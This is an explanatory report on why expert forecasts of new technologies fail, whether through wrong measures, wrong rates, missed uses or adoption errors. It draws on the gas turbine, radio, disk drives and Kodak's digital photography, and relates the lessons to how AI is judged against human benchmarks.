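# Judging new technologies by the old technology's measures: forecasting failures and what they mean for AI

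## What it means to judge a new technology by the old one's measures

People usually assess a new technology by first comparing it with the one already in use. They ask whether a digital camera prints as sharply as film, or whether a personal computer can run a company's accounts as well as a mainframe. This can mislead them, because a new technology sometimes wins by doing things the old one did badly or not at all. A popular explanation of some famous forecasting failures is that experts dismissed digital photography, personal computers and the internet because they graded each one on the main tasks of the technology it later displaced.

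That may well be right in some cases. But forecasts fail for other reasons too, and the failures look alike afterward because in each one an expert dismissed a technology that then succeeded. The difference matters to forecasters because changing the measure helps only if the original one was bad. It doesn't help an expert who chose a good measure but underestimated how fast the new technology would improve on it.

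### Cars, horses and AI

Several scholars now make the argument about AI. The best-known version comes from Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, who told a meeting of radiologists in December 2025 that people had framed the car as "a new type of horse". According to Klenske (2025), in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, Tufekci said that early worries about cars were therefore worries about horses: would cars go faster, and would they frighten the animals? People should have been talking about pollution, demand for oil and the growth of suburbs. Tufekci sees the same mistake in the habit of treating AI as a faster or better human mind. Health Data Management's *A tech observer says we're thinking about AI in the wrong way* has Tufekci applying the point to artificial general intelligence, the goal of a machine as smart as a person or smarter, which takes "the human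 as the benchmark". (In AI research a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Tufekci means any standard of comparison.)

Tufekci had put it differently in a lecture at MIT that February. According to The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025), Tufekci argued that cars beat horses because they were so much easier to get, not because they were faster. Tufekci calls the AI equivalent "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", meaning models that may be less clever than a person but are cheap and available everywhere. In an interview with GZERO Media, Tufekci pointed out that calculators already outdo people at some things, and said that society changes when AI lets companies and governments do at scale what used to be too difficult or expensive. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a related objection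 to the human comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, where they argue that it is a mistake to discuss large models mainly as intelligent agents.

The car illustrates this argument well but is rather weak evidence for it. The MIT remark is about why cars succeeded, while the remark to the radiologists is about how cars then changed the world, and a forecaster could easily get one right and the other wrong. The reports of the two talks also include no example of anyone who dismissed the car because it was slower than a horse. Cars became faster than horses, so a forecaster who looked only at speed would have predicted their success anyway.

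A test of "good enough" also needs a standard, and for most jobs the obvious one is the work of the person who does the job now. The human comparison then comes back as a pass mark, even if nobody cares any longer who does the job better.

### Four ways to get it wrong

In this report, the *incumbent* is the established technology, system or worker, and the *newcomer* is the new technology compared with it. An *incumbent measure* is a measure of performance that matters in the incumbent's main tasks, such as print quality for film. When the newcomer is an AI system, the incumbent is usually a person, and the incumbent measure might be a score on an exam written for people.

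A forecaster can then go wrong in at least four ways:

- A *wrong-measure error* happens when the forecaster scores the newcomer on an incumbent measure that does not decide its success.
- A *wrong-rate error* happens when the measure is relevant but the forecaster misjudges the newcomer's level on it, or how fast that level will rise.
- A *missed-use error* happens when the forecaster does not imagine what people will mainly use the newcomer for.
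- An *adoption error* happens when the forecaster judges the technology rightly but misjudges how fast people and organisations will take it up.

Someone in 1885 who was entirely right about the electric motor could still have been wrong by decades about when factories would adopt it. The economist Nathan Rosenberg's 1996 paper *Uncertainty and Technological Change* dates the electric age from the dynamos of the early 1880s. In 1910 only 25 percent of American factories used electric power, and it took another twenty years for the share to reach 75 percent. Owners of serviceable steam-driven plants did not want to scrap them, and to get the full benefit of electricity they had to lay out the whole factory differently. The new layout was what economists call a *complement*, something a new technology needs before it becomes useful.

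Any of these errors can be optimistic instead of pessimistic. Rosenberg mentions the Concorde, a spectacular success as an aircraft that cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Anyone who predicted commercial success from its flight performance also judged it by the wrong measure.

### The gas turbine

Rosenberg's paper is a standard source for stories about failed forecasts by experts, and two of them show why the errors need separate names. The first is about the gas turbine, which now powers jet aircraft. In 1940, Rosenberg writes, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft was quite impractical because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Existing piston engines weighed slightly over one pound per horsepower. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per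 horsepower.

Rosenberg's figures come from a 1941 US Navy bulletin, by way of a 1977 book. The committee's main subject was ships, and its report to the Secretary of the Navy, the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion*, is dated 10 June 1940. In *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, two US Navy officers, Simpson and Sawyer (1950), recall that the committee recommended a naval gas-turbine programme and that the Navy ordered a 3,500-horsepower test unit that December. So the committee did not dismiss the gas turbine altogether, though it did dismiss it for aeroplanes if Rosenberg's account is accurate.

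The ships may also explain the figure of 15 pounds per horsepower. Simpson and Sawyer put the steam machinery of a destroyer at 16, so a turbine at 15 would have been respectable in a ship. McCutcheon (2023), in *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)*, gives about 13 pounds per horsepower for industrial gas turbines of the period, and thinks that knowledge of these large machines put US Army planners off the idea of flying one. People seem to have assumed that an aircraft turbine would be about as heavy for its power as machines that had never needed to be light.

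Others used the same measure that summer and got a very different answer. In August 1940 the aircraft builder Jack Northrop offered the Navy a 2,000-horsepower gas turbine with an estimated weight of 2,500 pounds, or 1.25 pounds per horsepower, and guaranteed a figure below 2. The offer shows that a more favorable estimate was available, but it is weak evidence of what was achievable in 1940, because Northrop was asking for about a million dollars and the engine took years to build.

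The figure of 0.4 pounds per horsepower also needs checking, and it appears too low. A jet engine's useful horsepower is its thrust in pounds times the aircraft's speed in miles per hour, divided by 375. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) reports that the British engine first flown on 15 May 1941, the work of the Royal Air Force officer Frank Whittle, weighed 623 pounds, produced 850 pounds of thrust and drove its aircraft at 334 miles per hour. That comes to about 757 horsepower, so the engine weighed about 0.8 pounds per horsepower, or somewhat more if the thrust fell off in flight. To reach 0.4, the aircraft would have had to fly at nearly 690 miles per hour. Still, 0.8 is roughly level with a piston engine or better, and the committee's figure was more than ten times too high. German engineers had already flown a jet in secret in August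 1939, ten months before the committee reported.

Careful people could misjudge the number badly because modest improvements in a gas turbine's parts make a dramatic difference to its useful power. The turbine has to drive its own compressor, and only the power left over does useful work. If the turbine produces 100 units and the compressor uses 80, raising the turbine's output by a tenth increases the useful remainder from 20 to 30, a gain of half. Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, describes a "curious tendency" among engineers to take the low efficiencies of existing turbines and compressors as inevitable. Engineers generally thought the compressor Whittle wanted would probably reach 65 percent efficiency at most, and Whittle designed for 80. The sceptics had a reasonable idea of the technology's current state, since the compressor in Whittle's first engine, which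 ran in April 1937, performed far below expectations, but they underestimated how much the technology would improve.

Weight per horsepower was a sensible measure, since a plane can't fly if its engine is too heavy, but the committee got the rate wrong.

### Marconi's radio

According to Rosenberg, Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected people to use it mainly where they could not run a wire, between ships or from ship to shore. He thought the customers would be steamship companies, newspapers and navies that wanted to send private messages over long distances. Similarly, J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, said in 1915 that the wireless telephone would act mainly as an extension of the wire system. When someone first proposed public broadcasting, a man who later became a leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons.

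Marconi was not pessimistic about radio, and he was right that ships would want it, but he did not foresee households listening to music and news. This missed-use error also led him to the wrong measure, privacy. Anyone with a receiver can pick up a radio signal, which is a drawback for a private message service but the whole attraction of a broadcast. Telling Marconi to pick a better measure would not have helped, because he would first have had to think of broadcasting. David Sarnoff, who later ran the radio company RCA, did think of it, so people of the time could have foreseen it.

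It will not always be this clear whether an evaluator missed a use or chose the wrong measure. As a workable rule, the evaluator chose the wrong measure if they considered the new technology's eventual use but scored the technology on something irrelevant to that use. If they never considered that use, they missed it before choosing a measure.

### Three questions to ask of a failed forecast

To blame a failed forecast on the old technology's measure, one needs a yes to each of these questions:

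1. Did the evaluator use the incumbent measure?
2. Was the forecast wrong?
3. Would another measure available at the time have forecast better?

The old technology's measures are often the right ones, so an evaluator who uses them has not necessarily made a mistake. Simpson and Sawyer, writing about warships in 1950, compared the gas turbine with steam on fuel economy. They kept steam for ordinary cruising, because a gas turbine that matched its economy would have weighed nearly as much. They also noticed that a destroyer needs the top 70 percent of its power for only about 1 percent of its operating life. In those short bursts, lightness matters much more than fuel economy or long life, so they proposed gas turbines as boosters. They chose measures to suit each engine's job, and fuel economy, the old measure, was right for cruising.

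The words "available at the time" exclude measures that could only be known in hindsight. One way to check whether the measure was at fault is to keep it, correct the number, and see whether the forecast becomes right. The 1940 committee's forecast does, because the turbine no longer looks impractical when 15 pounds per horsepower is replaced with 0.8, or even with Northrop's 1.25.

In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards assessed the jet engine at the speeds propeller aircraft then flew. According to NASA's (2023) history of its Cleveland engine laboratory, he calculated that at about 250 miles per hour, the highest speed of the day, a jet would burn five times as much fuel as an engine with a propeller, and he recommended against further research. A better calculation at that speed would still have favored the propeller, because jets suit much higher speeds. Whittle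 started from a small aircraft flying at 600 miles per hour and 70,000 feet, where the cold air and the speed of the aircraft both help the engine. By 1941 American officials were also judging jets at high speed and altitude. Their specification for a first jet engine, quoted by the Aircraft Engine Historical Society, called for the equivalent of 600 horsepower at 500 miles per hour and 25,000 feet.

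Buckingham's study is a much better candidate for a wrong-measure error than the committee's, though it is not a pure case, because Buckingham also thought the engine would be too heavy and complex to fly. Buckingham could probably have used the better measure in 1923, although someone could object that nobody then had reason to ask about 600 miles per hour. Whittle was thinking about jet propulsion and gas turbines by 1928, and the advantages he saw came from ordinary physics.

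### Where the answers can come from

Documents from the time, such as company studies, committee reports and internal memos, are the place to check whether an evaluator used the incumbent measure. Later retellings are risky. Rosenberg's version of the aircraft story reached him through two other people and leaves out the ships, which were in the original. Theory mainly helps us know what to look for. Rosenberg thinks people tend to see a new technology in terms of the old one it eventually replaces. That is a reason to expect the error, but it doesn't show that any particular person made it.

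Experiments can test cause more directly. A researcher can show two groups the same unfamiliar product, ask only one group to compare it with a familiar one, and see whether their judgements differ. But such an experiment cannot easily track how the product fares over the next ten years, so it does not show whether the comparison made anyone's forecast worse.

Stories, however many one has, are nearly useless for estimating how common the error is. Rosenberg calls the paper's own evidence "anecdotal", and the economic historian Joel Mokyr wrote in a published reply that "anyone can have fun collecting technological predictions that did not materialize." Through hindsight selection, people remember the failed forecasts about technologies that later succeeded and forget the sceptics who were right. Only a count that includes successful and overoptimistic forecasts can show how often people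 make the wrong-measure error.

It is hardest to show that another measure would have produced a better forecast. The most convincing evidence is a rival who used another measure at the time and forecast correctly, as Whittle did against the engine experts and Sarnoff against the telephone men, though a single rival may have been lucky. Forecasts about AI are easier to check because many of them give a date and a number that anyone can later score. The score shows whether the forecast was wrong, but identifying the measure behind it also requires knowing the forecaster's reasoning.

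## Why evaluators use the old measure: theory and a disk-drive example

Evaluators usually have a reason to judge a new technology on the old one's tasks, since the old one has customers, prices and years of records, while the new one may be little more than a prototype. Rosenberg thinks such comparisons go wrong because nobody can know much about a technology that young. Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) blames well-run companies' habit of listening to their best customers. Rosenberg's explanation suggests that evaluators need better information, while Christensen's suggests that they need to talk to other people.

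### New technologies arrive unfinished

Most inventions are very primitive at first. The first electronic digital computer, ENIAC, was more than 100 feet long and had 18,000 vacuum tubes, and a machine that needs that many tubes to work at once will often break down. People like to mock Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, for seeing hardly any market for computers in the late 1940s, but Rosenberg thinks he was not necessarily far off about that machine. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become, which makes this a wrong-rate error.

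A new technology may also need a complement that nobody has developed yet. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for research behind the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves "had never been of any importance to communications". In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first to combine lasers with optical fibre, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

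A laser was of no particular use to a telephone company without a fibre that could carry its light a long way. Optical fibre existed in the early 1960s, and doctors were beginning to use it to look inside the body, but it was not good enough for telephone calls. Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, that left fibre out. To see what the laser was worth to the company, Bell's lawyers would have had to foresee a second invention and the combination of the two.

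Still, they used a poor test when they asked whether light had mattered to communications in the past, because the answer tells us little about a device that produces a new kind of light. The spectrum of light is about 1,000 times wider than the radio spectrum, so there was some reason to expect enormous capacity if anyone found a way to carry the signal. But the story comes from Townes, whose patent they were delaying, and even he wrote only that they refused "at first".

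Rosenberg's last step explains why people use the old technology's measure. A major innovation is often a whole new system, and improving one part of it does little good until the other parts improve too. People find it very hard to picture an entire system in advance, so they picture the new technology filling a gap in the system they already have. In the 1830s and 1840s, Rosenberg writes, people thought of railways as feeders to the canals, useful where the terrain ruled out a canal. Someone who saw railways that way would judge them by how well they brought goods to the water. How cheaply they could carry goods across a country would hardly matter, because the canals did that.

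A short line from a mine to a canal was in fact a feeder, so anyone who called it one was right. Rosenberg also gives the canal story in a single sentence and names nobody who held the view, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence that a particular forecaster was wrong. Carty's remark that the wireless telephone would be an extension of the wire system is a stronger example of the same habit.

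These steps lead to different errors. A person who judges an unfinished machine as if it were finished gets the rate wrong, and a missing complement can hide the main use. Only the habit of seeing a new technology as a supplement to the old one leads directly to judging it by the old one's measure.

The old technology can also improve. Builders of wooden sailing ships made some of their greatest advances between 1850 and 1880, just after iron steamships appeared, and new machinery cut the crew a ship needed by two-thirds. Rosenberg allows that the timing may have been a coincidence, but anyone who compared steam with sail in 1850 was judging it against a technology that was still improving.

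Joel Mokyr, in the reply published with Rosenberg's paper, doubts that predictions failed for lack of imagination. Fifty years earlier, plenty of people had imagined a 1990s in which space travel was common. Mokyr thinks prediction fails because nobody knows which inventions will appear or which will survive the market. Even among products that reach supermarket shelves, 70 percent disappear within a year. If Mokyr is right, choosing a better measure would help forecasters only a little.

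### Disk drives in 1981

Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied makers of computer disk drives because their industry changed so quickly. He collected the specifications of every model introduced between 1975 and 1994. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all but IBM's disk-drive operation had failed or been sold by 1995.

Christensen's data showed that the established firms led every innovation that improved drives on the measures their customers already used, including recording heads that cost IBM and its rivals more than $100 million each to develop. He calls these innovations *sustaining* technologies. The data did not support his first suspicion, that the technology had moved too fast for these firms. They faltered with a series of smaller drives, mostly built from off-the-shelf parts, which he calls *disruptive* technologies.

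His explanation rests on a chart with two lines, one for the performance that the technology supplies each year and one for the performance that a typical buyer wants. The typical mainframe (a large central computer) came with about 130 megabytes of disk capacity in 1974, and that figure grew by 15 percent a year. The capacity of the 14-inch drives used in mainframes grew by 22 percent a year. At those rates, the capacity that buyers want grows fourfold in ten years, while the capacity of the drives grows sevenfold. At some point many buyers cannot use any more capacity, and they start to choose between drives on another attribute, such as size. That gives an opening to a physically smaller drive that has just reached the capacity they need.

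In 1981 the standard drive for minicomputers, the mid-sized machines that companies such as DEC and Wang made, had 8-inch disks. The newcomer was a 5.25-inch drive that had been on sale for less than a year. Christensen compares a typical example of each:

| Attribute | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive | Which is better, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes | 8-inch, 6 times |
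| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds | 8-inch, about 5 times |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 | 8-inch, 4 times |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches | 5.25-inch, nearly 4 times |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds | 5.25-inch, 3.5 times |
| Price of one drive | $3,000 | $2,000 | 5.25-inch, a third cheaper |

Minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes per drive. To get 60 megabytes from the new, smaller drives, a maker would have had to buy six. Together they would have cost $12,000 instead of the older drive's $3,000, filled 900 cubic inches instead of 566, and weighed 36 pounds instead of 21.

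A desktop computer maker needed a single drive that fitted inside a desktop machine at a price its customers might pay, so the bottom three rows mattered most. The 8-inch drive's extra 50 megabytes were worth little to people who had nothing to fill them with, and its price of $50 per megabyte didn't help a buyer who had to take all 60 megabytes to get it. The 5.25-inch drive's slow access time mattered less because most desktop machines of 1981 had no hard drive and ran on floppy disks. According to the Computer History Museum's *1980*, a short history of the 5.25-inch drive, the 10-megabyte model that the new company Seagate introduced in late 1981 went into the XT, IBM's first personal computer with a hard disk. After 1984 hard disks were standard on new personal computers.

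So buyers can reach opposite verdicts from the same six figures, and each can be right for their own needs. But it is easier to know now than it was then which measures mattered to a desktop maker. Christensen says it was not at all clear in 1980 that many people could ever afford or use a hard drive on a desk. Seagate and its rivals found the market by trial and error, selling drives to anyone who would buy them.

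### Seagate asks its customers

A few years later Seagate was the established firm. In early 1985 its engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive, and its marketers showed them to existing customers, such as IBM and other sellers of full-sized desktop computers. Those customers wanted 40 and 60 megabytes for their next machines, but the prototype held 20 and cost more per megabyte. The program manager lowered the sales estimates, and the executives cancelled the drive.

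Conner Peripherals, a new company that Compaq had backed with $30 million, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987. It took in $113 million that year, nearly all of it from Compaq. The drives went mainly into portable computers, whose makers would accept less capacity in exchange for low weight, ruggedness and low power consumption. The industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of 3.5-inch drives by the time Seagate began shipping its own in early 1988.

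Seagate judged the new drive by the old measure, cost per megabyte. Christensen thinks its executives read their own market accurately, since desktop makers had no use for a lighter drive, but they apparently didn't ask people who wanted to build portables. Their error was mostly to miss a new use, and they relied on cost per megabyte because of whom they asked. This explanation differs from Rosenberg's because Seagate's engineers understood the new drive well. The obstacle was that the company's revenue came from customers who didn't want it.

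Capacity, the incumbent measure, was still useful for forecasting when a new drive would meet mainframe makers' needs. The 8-inch drive had itself been a newcomer between 1978 and 1980, when it held 10 to 40 megabytes and mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400. Mainframe requirements were growing by 15 percent a year and the capacity of 8-inch drives by more than 40 percent. At those rates, starting from 40 and 300 megabytes in 1980, the drives would catch up with the requirements in about ten years. Smaller mainframes needed less capacity, and 8-inch drives began to replace 14-inch drives in them by the mid-1980s. Eventually every maker of 14-inch drives left the industry.

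A forecaster in 1980 would have had only a couple of years of data on 8-inch drives, so that calculation deserves limited weight. Still, capacity was the right measure for predicting when small drives would enter the mainframe market, though it gave the wrong answer about who would buy them first.

### How a worse product can win

Christensen's chart doesn't explain why a mainframe or minicomputer buyer would switch to a drive that still holds less than the old one. Ron Adner, a strategy scholar then at the business school INSEAD, offered an answer in his 2002 paper *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* In Adner's model, each buyer has a minimum performance requirement and won't buy a product below it at any price. Above the minimum, each improvement adds less value than the last. Buyers pick the product with the largest gap between its value to them and its price.

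Suppose a buyer needs at least 40 megabytes, and a drive with exactly 40 is worth $2,000 to them. (All of these numbers are invented.) The next 10 megabytes add $640, the 10 after that add $320, and so on, halving each time. The old drive costs $2,000 and the new one $1,500, and both improve over time:

| Period | Old drive | New drive | Worth minus price, old | Worth minus price, new | Buyer chooses |
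|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 megabytes | 30 megabytes | $640 | worthless | old |
| 2 | 60 megabytes | 40 megabytes | $960 | $500 | old |
| 3 | 100 megabytes | 60 megabytes | $1,260 | $1,460 | new |

The old drive's lead doubles from 20 megabytes to 40 between the second period and the third, and that is when it loses. Its lead in the second period was worth $960 to the buyer, because it covered the first 20 megabytes above the minimum. In the third period a lead of 40 megabytes is worth only $300, which is less than the $500 the buyer saves. In general, once the newcomer meets the minimum and is worth its price, it wins when

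price of old − price of new > worth of old − worth of new.

The new drive in this example has no new attribute and wins on price alone. Capacity still mattered, because the new drive could not have won without reaching 40 megabytes. In all three periods, an evaluator who asked which drive held more would have misjudged how close the contest was. The useful questions were whether the new drive held enough and what the extra capacity was worth.

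The buyer's minimum can also change. If it had risen to 70 megabytes by the third period, the new drive would still be worthless. In the real industry, the capacity that came with a typical minicomputer rose by about 25 percent a year, and 5.25-inch drives caught up because their capacity rose by about 50 percent a year, so a forecaster has to get both rates roughly right.

Adner also asks how much one group of buyers values improvements made for another. Desktop and minicomputer users both wanted more capacity over time, so progress that desktop sales paid for eventually made the small drive attractive to minicomputer makers too. If desktop users had wanted only lighter drives, the small drive might have stayed in desktop computers.

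Adner and Zemsky (2005), in *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition*, extended the mathematics with a model in which the threat to the old technology depends on the rates of technological advance, the number of firms using each technology, the relative sizes of the market segments, and whether firms can charge different buyers different prices. A forecaster could at least try to estimate all of these while the technologies are still competing.

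### Picking the winning attribute in advance

It is much harder to say beforehand which new attribute will matter, or whether any will. The economist Joshua Gans makes this point in a passage reprinted in Knowledge Problem's *Critiquing the Theory of Disruptive Innovation*. A potentially disruptive technology does badly on the standard measure and well on something else, and anyone can check that when it appears. But plenty of bad ideas fit the same description. To disrupt an industry, a technology must also improve quickly on the measures the industry already values, and nobody can be sure of that until later.

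In Digitopoly's *Do disruptive technologies really overturn market leadership* (2013), Gans concludes that established firms ignore disruptive technologies because the vast majority fail. If all of them succeeded, the firms would have learned to adopt them early. A company that passes on a new technology that later succeeds may therefore have made a sensible bet and lost.

In the fullest critique, *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, Danneels (2004) objects that Christensen never gives exact criteria for calling a technology disruptive. Christensen describes disruptive technologies as typically simpler, cheaper, and more reliable and convenient. Yet DVDs always had a better picture than videocassettes, and Amazon began in the mainstream book market, not at its low end. It's unclear whether such cases fall outside the theory or are exceptions to it.

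Danneels also points out that all of Christensen's case studies are of technologies that succeeded. The satellite telephone network Iridium had a striking new attribute, calls from almost anywhere on Earth, but it failed. Danneels acknowledges that Christensen never claimed every potentially disruptive technology succeeds, but studying only the successes means choosing cases with hindsight. Danneels cites the management scholar Jay Barney, who suggested that some firms may simply have been lucky in their choice of technology, and that other people supplied the reasons afterwards.

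Christensen advised managers to chart the performance buyers demand against the performance each technology supplies. Danneels thinks this is fairly easy in hindsight, when the historian knows which attribute to plot. Managers deciding in advance have to forecast both lines, often for a technology with almost no history. Disk drives are also unusually simple, because buyers choose mainly on capacity and size. Danneels lists well over a dozen attributes that car buyers trade off against one another, from acceleration to theft risk.

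Even the disk-drive history is in dispute. Danneels reports that David McKendrick and two colleagues found a clear case of new firms prevailing and established firms failing only in the move to 5.25-inch drives. That is the comparison in Christensen's table, so the table may show the best case rather than the usual one. Andrew King and Christopher Tucci found that drive makers with experience in older markets were more likely than others to enter new ones and less likely to go out of business. Those results don't quite contradict Christensen, who claimed that the leaders lost their lead, which a firm can do without closing.

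Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) reply in *Disruptive Innovation* that the theory has improved as researchers looked for cases that didn't fit. It now separates newcomers that enter at the bottom of an existing market from those, like the early personal computer, whose first customers had not been buying any comparable product. It also treats disruption as relative to a firm. The internet, for example, helped catalogue retailers do what they already did but threatened shops. "No innovation is inherently disruptive", they conclude. That answers one of Danneels's questions, but it makes forecasting harder, because a forecaster cannot tell from a product's specifications alone whether it is disruptive. The forecaster also needs to know how each company makes money and where the new product's makers will choose to sell it.

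Christensen and colleagues add that managers have used the theory, including Andy Grove, the head of the chipmaker Intel, who launched several projects based on it. This is weak evidence, since it leaves out any managers who followed the same advice and failed.

The other reply is about method. The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in *The New Yorker* in 2014, partly for relying on hand-picked cases. Deloitte's rebuttal, *Of waves and ripples*, argues that Lepore confuses building a theory with testing it. The distinction is fair, since a researcher can reasonably get an idea from a few striking successes, provided that someone then tests it on other cases.

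For disk drives, the candidates for the new attribute were easy to identify. A specification sheet in 1981 showed that the 5.25-inch drive was smaller, lighter and cheaper to buy. It was harder to find out who would pay for those things, and how many such people there were. When an even smaller drive, with 1.8-inch disks, appeared in 1992, its largest initial market turned out to be portable heart monitors. A forecaster using the theory would have known to look for buyers who cared more about size than capacity, but not to look for them in heart monitoring.

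As a remedy, Danneels proposes listing every technology that came out of some scientific field, such as genetics or nuclear physics, including the ones that went nowhere, and tracing what happened to each. Since the outcomes could take several decades to observe, Danneels thinks the study would have to be historical.

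## Digital photography: what Kodak forecast

The Eastman Kodak Company dominated film photography for most of the twentieth century. One of its engineers built the first portable digital camera in 1975, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2012. In the popular version of the story, Kodak's managers compared digital pictures with film, found them poor and ignored the technology. Enough Kodak documents survive to check that version, starting with those about the office copier.

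### A million copiers

In 1953 Kodak introduced the Verifax, a desktop copier. Its chemicals stained users' clothes, but using it was still better than retyping a letter, and by 1958 Kodak was selling $30 million worth a year. At about that time, Paul Barbee, a Kodak sales manager, forecast that the world would eventually install a million copiers, according to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history of Kodak's attempts to renew itself. He extrapolated from Kodak's own offices, which used one Verifax for every 100 employees, or for every ten typewriters. Bert Cross of 3M, a rival maker, expected the world to reach a million copiers by 1965.

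In 1959 Xerox introduced the 914, which copied onto plain paper at the touch of a button. It was as big as a desk and would have cost $30,000 to buy, so Xerox leased it and charged by the copy. The average 914 made enough copies in its first year to cover its manufacturing, selling and overhead costs, and customers typically made even more copies the next year. The whole copier market had been worth $185 million in 1957, and by 1977 Americans were spending $2.9 billion a year on plain-paper copying. Kodak launched its own plain-paper copier in 1975, designed for customers who made 40,000 to 300,000 copies a month. Even 40,000 a month is about 1,900 every working day, probably more than anyone would have made on a Verifax.

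Barbee's ratio measured how much people copied when copying was a nuisance, so it could not show how much they would copy once it was easy. This was mostly a missed-use error, because Barbee left the plain-paper copier out rather than scoring it badly. Whether the figure of a million machines was too low is hard to say, because Vinokurova and Kapoor give no later worldwide count. But a count of machines was a poor guide to a business that came to depend on the number of copies each machine made.

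Kodak had better reason than most companies to expect this. Its first camera, in 1888, let people take pictures by pressing a button instead of handling heavy equipment and corrosive chemicals, and amateur photography became a mass market. Vinokurova and Kapoor point out the parallel with the 914. But Barbee could have learned from it only that people would copy more, not how much more.

In a popular companion story, outside consultants advised IBM against the Xerox 914 copier. Vinokurova and Kapoor do not mention this, but they do record that IBM's practice of leasing its machines inspired Xerox's, and that IBM entered the copier market only in 1970. Those facts are consistent with the story but don't confirm it or show what the consultants measured, so the episode is not evidence that they used the wrong measure.

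Kodak's next copier forecast was also too low. In 1975 its chief executive, Walter Fallon, justified the new machine with industry projections that the high-volume part of the market would grow by 15 percent a year until 1980. Between 1978 and 1983 it grew by 46 percent a year. Kodak's machine set the standard for copy quality, but its sales grew by only 28 percent a year, largely because Xerox and IBM had far more salespeople and technicians. Some customers were also content with poorer copies than Kodak's.

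### What Kodak's records can show

Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 27 people who had made decisions about digital technology at Kodak, and checked their memories against annual reports, regulatory filings, executives' speeches and the employee newspaper. These sources are good for dates, budgets and stated reasons, but weaker on what managers privately believed. Some interviewees had invented the products in question, and some internal documents survive because an interviewee kept them.

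Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital camera business from 1997 to 2003, recalls in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline* that management avoided discussing the decline of film in public, for fear of causing it. An optimistic speech about film is therefore poor evidence that the speaker expected film to last. Spending is better evidence of what a company expects, because companies rarely fund a technology for decades if they expect nothing from it.

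### Sasson's camera and the ten-year estimate

In 1975 Steven Sasson, an electrical engineer in Kodak's photographic equipment division, finished a digital camera. It recorded 10,000 pixels using a charge-coupled device, a light-sensitive chip developed at Bell Labs. Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it. Managers doubted that customers wanted to look at their photographs on a television, and they thought the resolution was too low and the cost too high.

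Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) quote Sasson's forecast from a 1976 technical report in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, an earlier draft of their history. Sasson imagined a small colour camera with a removable memory, whose pictures people could send over ordinary communication channels as well as print. He expected its resolution to be at least comparable to that of 110 film, a small format for snapshots. That was a much easier target than the 35-millimetre film that Kodak's executives later used for comparison. The forecast gives no date, so we can't judge its timing.

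Two quotations have shaped the story of how management reacted. Sasson later summed up the response as "that's cute—but don't tell anyone about it." When Sasson's supervisor asked whether the work should continue, the head of the division, Douglass Harvey, reportedly answered, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Both quotations come from people's memories and may have been embellished in retelling. Harvey's answer, if accurate, suggests that he took the technology seriously, since someone sure the camera would fail would have had little need to hope for it.

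In August 1981 Sony showed a prototype electronic still camera, the Mavica, with 279,300 pixels. A large retailer that processed Kodak film then asked Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether to worry. Barabba carried out a large study with the chief executive's support. According to *How Kodak Failed* (2018), the study compared the likely adoption of film and digital photography using the cost of the equipment, the quality of images and prints, and how well cameras, displays and printers would work together. Barabba concluded that digital photography could replace film, but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare.

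The article is by a colleague of Barabba's and takes the story from Barabba's own book. Vinokurova and Kapoor do not mention the study in their published history, so its details come only from Barabba, who has a stake in the story. If his account is right, the study avoided the narrowest form of the wrong-measure error, because it considered cost and the complements a digital camera would need as well as print quality, which was film's own measure.

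Other forecasts from the period help to put the ten-year estimate in context:

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technology will replace film in the 2000s | Kodak, 1978 | Digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002 |
| Kodak has about ten years to prepare | Barabba, 1981 | Worldwide sales first passed one million digital cameras a year in 1999 |
| The Mavica will cost about $660 | Sony, 1981 | Sony launched it in the United States in 1987 at $4,000 |
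| Kodak's digital business will break even in 1997 | George Fisher, Kodak's chief executive | It lost $440 million that year and did not break even until 2003 |

*How Kodak Failed* says history proved Barabba's conclusions "remarkably accurate". His ten-year estimate was right, and even a little cautious, if it meant how long film would be safe, but about a decade early if it meant when digital would take over. Kodak began selling a digital camera to professionals in 1991 for $20,000 to $25,000, and had sold 974 of them by 1994.

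The 1978 forecast looks even better, but the drafts of Vinokurova and Kapoor's history don't explain how Kodak arrived at it, and the published article leaves it out. It was also easier to get right than a forecast of a single year, because "the 2000s" covers a whole decade.

None of the forecasters in the table was too pessimistic about digital cameras. Sony expected a much lower price than it achieved, and Fisher, whom Kodak hired from the electronics company Motorola in 1993, expected customers sooner than they came. Fisher later said, "We thought that digital would come fast". These wrong-rate and adoption errors were too optimistic.

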